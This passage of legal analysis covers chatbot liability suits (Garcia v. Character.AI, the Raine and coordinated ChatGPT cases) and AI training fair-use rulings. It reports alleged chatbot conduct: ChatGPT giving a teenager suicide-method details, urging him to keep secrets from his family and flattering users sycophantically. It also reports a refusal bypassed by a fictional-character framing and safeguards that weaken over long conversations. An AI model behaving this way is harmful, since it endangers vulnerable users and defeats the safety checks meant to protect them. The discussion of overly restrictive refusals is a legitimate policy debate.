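Readers' rights might fill that gap. Justice Antonin Scalia observed that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers, and Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct. CDT and EFF cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist literature from abroad. It didn't matter that the writers were foreigners, but they were still people. *Lamont* doesn't settle the new question of whether readers have the same right to text that no person wrote.

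FIRE also argued that if AI output is not speech, it cannot defame anybody, yet courts keep hearing libel suits about it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one of them, the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. These suits show that people read AI output as statements. But a false accusation can ruin somebody's reputation whether or not a person meant it, so a court could allow a libel suit without deciding that the output was anybody's protected expression.

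### The app and the ideas inside it

The company's other main defense was that Character.AI is a service, so product liability law does not apply. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In one case Conway cited, a mother sued the maker of a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But a Florida trial judge had let someone hit by a Lyft driver sue over Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

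Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's case, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained that the company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm".

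A company can check ages without changing what its chatbots write. The chatbots' mannerisms are a harder case because they consist of words. FIRE quoted a federal judge in Illinois who rejected a similar argument in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a suit over video games. The judge compared the argument to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and then claiming that the order doesn't affect a book's content. This is a good objection to the claim about mannerisms, but not to the one about age checks.

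Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this would eliminate her distinction, since everything a chatbot writes depends on its design. A jury would have needed a stricter test, such as whether an age check would have kept this boy off the app.

### What survived

Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. The failure-to-warn and deceptive practices claims also went forward, the latter based partly on messages stating that the characters were real people. Conway also allowed a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16, and one over the subscription fees and personal data that the defendants had allegedly gained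 from the boy.

The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In Florida, such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be aimed at the person suing or happen in front of them. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders so that Garcia could gather evidence on the question.

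Google remained a defendant on Garcia's allegations that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective one. To show what Google knew, she relied on its own employees' research into the dangers of its language models. This made Google's safety research part of the case against it, though Garcia's complaint was that Google had helped despite knowing the danger.

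Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's lawyers, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to go to court, which is a fair description of what Garcia won.

### What each answer would mean for a safeguard

Suppose a state required companion chatbots to stop a role-play and give a crisis line number whenever a child mentions suicide. If chatbot output is not speech, the state would need little more than a sensible reason. If the output is fully protected, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, because the duty depends on what the conversation is about. The state would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing child suicide is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would be over whether a narrower rule could serve that interest.

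Judges can be demanding when social media safeguards face free speech challenges, but they do not block every safeguard, as three preliminary rulings show. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado requirement that platforms tell minors about the supposed health effects of social media, finding that it would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Three months later, another judge relied on *Moody* in blocking Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper, 2026). But in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly lifted an injunction against a California law because NetChoice had not shown that it would probably win its challenge to a duty to estimate children's ages (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026).

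The same limits apply to jury verdicts, since a court that orders a company to pay damages for its speech is restricting that speech. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the company's motion to dismiss relied on a long series of rulings throwing out suits against media companies over harmful content. In one, from 1979, a Florida judge refused to hold television networks liable to a boy who blamed televised violence for his own. If chatbot output has the same protection, a verdict could still rest on a missing age check, but probably not on what a character said.

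Denying protection altogether also has dangers. EFF warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE asks whether officials could require every AI system to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, from answers about military history. These examples have little to do with protecting a 14-year-old, but a flat rule that AI output is not speech would offer no obvious way to prevent such measures. Courts would do better to protect AI output in general and uphold narrow safeguards for children.

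### Outside voices and the failed appeal

When Conway ruled on the speech question, the only outside brief before her was the Colorado clinic's. The clinic had also asked her not to dismiss the case before the parties could develop the facts. Her order mentions the brief once and never discusses its arguments, although she did decide to wait for the facts.

The companies then asked the judge to let them appeal immediately. A federal judge can allow this when a disputed legal question controls the case and answering it early would help end the case sooner. More outsiders now offered briefs, all supporting an appeal. FIRE cited *Zeran* to show that a single early ruling can shape the law for decades. CDT and EFF took no position on who should win the case. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, wrote one brief about speech and another about Google's liability. In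 the Google brief, they warned that cloud providers and payment companies could face lawsuits over whatever their customers build (NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, 2025).

Garcia's side answered that the speech question might be important or influential, but that deciding it would do little to advance the case (Mealey's *Family* (2025)). In July 2025 Conway refused four requests to file amicus briefs, apparently these four, and called such briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal (Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025)). She then refused to allow the appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations as well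 as the law.

### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. In a joint statement quoted by Legal Newsline, the families' lawyers and Character.AI praised the company's recent steps on teenage safety and urged the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards.

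The most important of those steps came before the settlement, in the autumn of 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This went further than the age checks and filters in Garcia's complaint, and no judge had ordered it. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but the company was also facing public criticism, and Garcia had testified to a Senate committee that September.

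No court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused the boy's death or whether Google knew of a defect. The Eleventh Circuit, whose ruling would have bound federal trial judges in Florida, never considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that Conway's order would encourage more lawsuits, whatever their outcome. By October 2026 the speech defense was back in federal court, in a widow's lawsuit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

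## The ChatGPT injury cases

*Garcia* settled before the plaintiff had to prove that a chatbot's design was defective. The next cases likely to test that claim are in San Francisco, where bereaved families and injured users are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide.

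### From one family to 33 lawsuits

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about his anxiety. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The chatbot allegedly gave him detailed information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to help write a suicide note. His parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

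The two organisations that had represented Megan Garcia filed seven more suits in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or far too eager to agree with its users (Fortune, 2025).

California lets one judge manage similar cases from different counties. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination for twelve suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents a murder victim's estate, opposed it. The order paused the cases, including OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, until a new judge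 took over.

The group has grown quickly. In July plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who runs the proceeding, approved four co-leads, a liaison and a six-member steering committee to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI in one week of October, while eight states sued separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

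The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally sound.

The first ChatGPT trials might come about as they have in California's social media cases, where Judge Kuhl, who presided over K.G.M.'s trial, schedules a few test cases, known as "bellwethers", to go to trial first. Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* reports that her group has nearly 3,000 cases and that the next round of trials after this autumn's is due in March 2027. In the ChatGPT cases, an appeal could matter more than a verdict. Murphy named the First Appellate District, a state appeals court, to review them, and a published opinion from that court would bind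 trial judges throughout California, where OpenAI and several of its main competitors have their headquarters.

### Design, warnings and care

To win a design defect claim under strict liability, the Raines must show that ChatGPT's design was defective and was a substantial factor in Adam's death. In a negligence claim, the jury judges the company's conduct rather than the product, asking whether a reasonably careful developer would have tested, changed and released the model as OpenAI did.

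A failure-to-warn claim concerns what OpenAI should have told users and parents about dangers it knew or could have known about. The complaint says the company should have disclosed that users can become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. The Raines must also show that a warning would have made a difference, and they say it would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose family joined the litigation this autumn, says his son would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. People can easily believe such things in hindsight, but a warning to parents seems more likely to work than another disclaimer on a teenager's screen.

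Like Character Technologies, OpenAI denies that its chatbot is a product, and it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in court filings. Judge Conway's contrary ruling in *Garcia* does not bind California courts, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points to conflicting decisions about social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the state asked whether each disputed feature was a product. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

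### California's two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect in two ways. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to befriend a child and then give him suicide instructions, or expects its safety features to degrade during normal use.

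That argument would appeal to a jury, but a judge might not let the jury use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court reserved it for cases in which everyday experience tells users how safe a product should be. OpenAI could argue that few people know how a language model should behave after thousands of messages. The Raines could reply that nobody needs an expert to judge a chatbot that helps a child plan his death.

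Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Plaintiffs usually propose a safer design anyway, because jurors want to know what the company should have done instead.

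### What a safer ChatGPT might have been

The Raines propose a safer design in which the chatbot stops conversations about self-harm and refers the user to people who can help. Their main evidence that OpenAI could have built this is that the company had allegedly built much of it already. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate content, including self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that".

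In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. It said the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations that call for extra care. ChatGPT continued to refuse requests for copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse.

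But the complaint overstates the old rule. It describes a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guidelines it reproduces define self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously doing any of those things. In the 2025 version, OpenAI still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines therefore need to show how the chatbot behaved under each set of rules, and what OpenAI knew when it changed them.

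Experts could test this more directly than they could with a crashed car. If OpenAI has kept the old model, the experts could give it Adam's messages hundreds of times, with and without a rule to stop, and count the dangerous answers. The experiment would be imperfect because a refusal would have changed what Adam wrote next. According to the complaint, he got past one refusal by saying he was building a fictional character.

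OpenAI's own evaluations would also be evidence. In August 2025 the company published a safety report (a "system card") for its later model GPT-5. In their complaint, the plaintiffs infer from this report that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test about self-harm instructions when asked single questions, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several exchanges. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions".

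The 73.5 percent score comes from a set of test conversations and does not measure how often ChatGPT failed real users who mentioned suicide. It is probably the most useful number in the complaint, because OpenAI could have run this kind of test before release. In discovery, the families will want to know when OpenAI first ran the test and who saw the result.

The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google event by one day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Some of the evidence for this comes from the team that evaluates catastrophic risks. A rushed review of those risks is worrying, but a thorough one might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager, so emails about the self-harm tests would help the Raines more.

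Monitoring records are another source of evidence. OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and never ended a conversation. The last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, got a self-harm score of zero, so a filter that judged each message separately would have missed the photograph. A rule that responded to months of earlier flags might have worked, but a jury would need to know how many other users it would have cut off, and how many of them were in danger.

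OpenAI could argue that ending a conversation abandons a person who may have nobody else to talk to. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide before dying by it. Nobody knows how many others it helped. But OpenAI has options besides continuing the conversation and going silent. The complaint cites a group of clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to answer any suicidal message by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and by giving a crisis number. This would take little effort and would address much of the objection.

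The opacity of language models is a further difficulty. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another, and it suggests that such systems may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. This is a problem for the claim that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, because that trait emerged from training. It is much less of a problem for claims about an instruction not to quit a conversation, or about a filter that flags messages without doing anything about them, because people at OpenAI chose both.

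OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. California generally does not let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, but its supreme court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, where it can help show that a safer design was feasible. This gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

### OpenAI's answer on causation

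In November 2025 OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The complaint itself quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

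Adam's history does not defeat the claim, because a substantial factor does not have to be the only factor, and a product can do more harm to someone who is already ill. The referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because if ChatGPT told Adam to seek help 100 times, OpenAI's system detected the danger each time and still kept the conversation going.

The Raines have a harder time showing that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had stopped, because he could have found information about methods elsewhere. Their better argument is about the encouragement and the advice to keep things secret, which he would not have got from a search engine.

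### Two rulings on one day in April

On April 13, 2026, two San Francisco judges issued rulings that bear on how OpenAI runs ChatGPT. In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a woman alleged that GPT-4o had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and produced false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers his chat logs within four days (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

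Kahn's order required little new of OpenAI, which said it had suspended the account the day before she sued. But the order made the company's own decision a legal duty for a few weeks, and within days it produced the kind of record that other plaintiffs wait months for. That record consisted of a user's private conversations, so the quick disclosure meant less privacy for that user. Press coverage does not make clear what happened at the May hearing, and a temporary order sets no precedent.

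Her allegations about OpenAI's reviewers may be more important than the order. She says an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down. She alleges that a member of the safety team restored it the next day, even though the man's chats named people he was targeting. Plans for overseeing AI often rely on a person to check automated decisions. If she is right, shutting down the account was the better decision, and a court would have to examine how OpenAI trains and supervises the people who can overrule the system.

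Judge Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck* a few weeks earlier, issued the other ruling. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were trying to kill him. First County Bank sued OpenAI in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, while Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state court was already hearing a case about the same events.

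Seeborg refused to halt the federal case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and OpenAI might have known more about self-harm than about violence towards others. He did not rule on ChatGPT's design, but two judges may now reach different conclusions about the same man's conversations with the same model. If they do, OpenAI would in practice have to design for the stricter ruling.

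### What standard of care, and for which harms?

If the cases do not settle, courts will have to decide what a careful AI developer does. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the first eight suits claim negligence per se, which would let a court treat breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself. If no suitable law exists, a court would probably start from what OpenAI allegedly failed to do. A modest standard would require developers to test models in the long conversations people actually have, check the effects of loosening a safeguard before doing so, and act on their own systems' warnings. The Raines want more, including age verification and automatic stops.

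The duty would be clearest for users in a mental health crisis, whose cases dominate the litigation. Plaintiffs have also begun to sue over medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another family blames GPT-4o for their son's fatal overdose and alleges that earlier versions had sometimes refused questions about drug use (eWeek, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*). As in *Raine*, an older and more cautious version would be evidence that a safer design was feasible.

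Duties to people who never used ChatGPT are less certain. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

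Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), psychotherapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A court might extend that duty to a developer whose staff have read a specific threat. The court should hesitate to go further, because a company liable for every missed report will report harmless users, such as people writing thrillers.

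One objection to all of these suits is that they would lead developers to tune models to the injuries that reach court. People sue over harms that leave a grieving family and a chat log. A user whom ChatGPT needlessly refuses to help has little to sue over, and nobody can sue over a pandemic that a future model might help to cause. OpenAI has already reversed course under this kind of pressure. In October 2025 Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less useful to many people, and that OpenAI would relax the limits.

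Supporters of the suits can reply that duties to test and warn are not limited to one kind of harm. A developer that tests its safeguards over long conversations may find that they fail for questions about weapons as well as suicide, and a rule about restoring flagged accounts would cover the account in *Doe*. This reply seems right about the methods developers would adopt, but less so about which harms they would prioritize. Negligence law requires care only against foreseeable harm, and the easiest way to prove that a harm was foreseeable is to point to earlier victims, which large-scale disasters caused by AI do not have. OpenAI would still struggle to call such disasters unforeseeable, since it employs a team to evaluate them.

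## The first fair use rulings on AI training

The families suing OpenAI have to show that a chatbot hurt somebody. Authors and music publishers can sue much earlier, because they object to the copying that developers do to train an AI system. Developers usually answer that this copying is fair use. Courts have ruled on that defense in three cases: *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The plaintiffs didn't sue over safety, but the cases affect which data developers use, what records they keep and which outputs they block.

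### The four factors

A judge deciding whether copying is fair weighs four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The others are the nature of the original work (a novel gets more protection than a factual report), how much of it the copier took, and how the copying affects the work's value or potential market. Most of these factors favor a critic who quotes one paragraph of a novel, and all of them weigh against someone who posts the whole novel online.

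The law has no formula for combining the fair use factors. In *Ross*, the trial judge treated market effect as the most important and purpose as the next, according to Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*. Training is hard to judge on either factor because a developer copies whole works, but nobody reads the copies, and the finished model usually produces something different from the originals.

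### Ross: a search engine trained on Westlaw

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to Ross, a startup that wanted to train a competing search engine on it. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant, and the contractor's writers had based thousands of the questions on headnotes. Ross's search engine showed users only passages from public opinions, not the headnotes.

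In February 2025, Bibas's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) rejected Ross's fair use defense. It revised his 2023 ruling, which had left most of the dispute for a jury. He decided the second and third factors for Ross and the first and fourth for Thomson Reuters. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes him as writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", so it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train a search tool. Bibas then let Ross appeal immediately, which Judge Conway refused to allow in *Garcia*.

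The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026, in the first federal appeals decision on AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a product for the same purpose. The intermediate training step made the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

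The appeals court was harder on Ross than Bibas had been. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross lost the third factor too, although it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's headnotes. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker. The court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

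The court also distinguished Ross's system from chatbots, explaining that the system was not generative AI because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Solow-Niederman had worried that judges would apply the answer in this case to chatbots, and the distinction makes that less likely but doesn't prevent it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for a rights holders' group that hopes those litigants succeed.

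A generative model has a better claim to be transformative than the search engine in *Ross* because it writes new text, but that text can also compete with the works it learned from. The part of *Ross* that other courts are most likely to adopt is its method of looking past the training step to the product. That method gave a clear answer for a search engine with one function, but it will give a much less clear one for a chatbot that people use to write code, plan meals and summarise novels.

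### Bartz: lawful training, unlawful library

William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Three authors had sued over books that Anthropic used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from sites such as Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept the files in a central library, from which it picked books for training.

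Alsup judged each of these uses separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair, and noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair, since Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he rejected the fair use defense for the pirated library, which Anthropic meant to keep whether or not it trained on a given book.

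That left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, and the class came to cover about 480,000 works, so the theoretical maximum was over $70 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The agreement did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. It covered only past conduct, and the authors kept any claims over what Claude writes.

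Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Mills calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, which is misleading because Anthropic paid for acquiring pirated books, and Alsup had already found the training itself lawful.

### Kadrey: the market dilution theory

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over pirated books it used to train its Llama models. Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because of a harm he called market dilution.

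Under this theory, a model trained on romance novels can help people produce new ones in enormous numbers and at almost no cost. Even if none of the new books copies a sentence from an old one, together they could reduce what human authors earn. Chhabria expected well-known writers to suffer less than unknown ones, whom readers might never find. He counted these losses as market harm under the fourth factor.

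The authors lost because they had barely made this argument and had no real evidence for it. They had argued instead that Llama could repeat their books, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also claimed to have lost licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this claim as circular, since an author can demand a fee only if the copying isn't fair use. He stressed that he had ruled only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful.

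The table shows how the judges decided each factor. "For" means in favour of fair use.

| Ruling | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court | Against | For | For | Against |
| *Ross*, appeals court | Against | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| *Bartz*, training | For | Against | For | For |
| *Bartz*, pirated library | Against | Against | Against | Against |
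| *Kadrey* | For | Against | For | For, on the evidence offered |

### Where Alsup and Chhabria disagree

Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well because they may grow up to write competing books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a child who learns to write does not enable somebody else to publish thousands of books a week. He thought Alsup had brushed the market harm aside.

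Chhabria is right that scale matters, and the statute makes the effect on the market a factor without requiring that the competing work be a copy. But his theory is hard to limit. In a later case, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) objects that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition. It cites the example of the camera, which portrait painters once feared but which revived interest in portraits. A court applying the theory would at least need evidence that AI-written books had taken sales from the plaintiffs' books, not just that there are more books.

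The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a library as a separate use with its own purpose. Chhabria thought a court had to judge the downloading by what Meta wanted the books for, and wrote that calling it piracy "begs the question". EFF correctly points out that Alsup never quite ruled that using pirated copies can't be fair use. He expressed doubts, then wrote that he did not need to decide the case on that basis. This will not reassure a developer much, because the kind of downloading that Chhabria excused cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

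Both men rejected lost training fees as a market harm, which puts them at odds with Bibas.

### Appeals and pending decisions

No appeals court has ruled on training a generative model. The settlement ended *Bartz* before an appeals court could review it. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the conflicting rulings. The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but most of the generative AI suits are in California and New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI.

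The next important ruling may be in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not sue over Claude's answers. Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

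The two sides have also argued over whether Anthropic needed the songs. The publishers pointed to its statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics. Anthropic answered that it needed essentially all the text on the public web and picked up the lyrics as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). After *Ross*, a judge might well ask whether copying all that text was necessary or just convenient. At a hearing in late October, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

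*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, could settle more about data sources. According to EFF, the authors want Judge Charles Breyer to deny fair use to any developer that did not license or lawfully acquire every copy in its training data. Breyer set a hearing for October 30. Neither he nor Lee appears to have ruled yet.

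Breyer set a procedure for outside groups to file amicus briefs, which few trial judges do. EFF and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, filed for the defendants. The Association of American Publishers (2026) filed for the authors with two other publishing groups, arguing that models exploit books for their expression and then generate substitutes for them. One of those groups, which represents scientific publishers, told the court that it champions "truthful, responsible, and reliable AI systems". That is about as close as these briefs come to a safety interest, and the phrase refers to systems that pay for articles.

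### Keeping records or hiding them

Outside auditors would like to know what a model trained on. They could then check whether the data included research on dangerous pathogens, or whether it included the developer's test questions, which would make the model's scores unreliable. Copyright law gives developers reasons both to keep records of their training data and to avoid keeping them.

Plaintiffs can use a developer's disclosure of its training sources against it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* relied on that paper when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Fear of lawsuits may explain the change, but this is an inference, and it is probably not the whole explanation.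 In March, OpenAI had already stopped describing its training data, citing competition and safety.

Disclosure in one case can also lead to a new lawsuit. The music publishers learned from *Bartz* that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books. When Lee would not let them add that to their existing case, they filed a second suit against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, covering more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed their claims in early November but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

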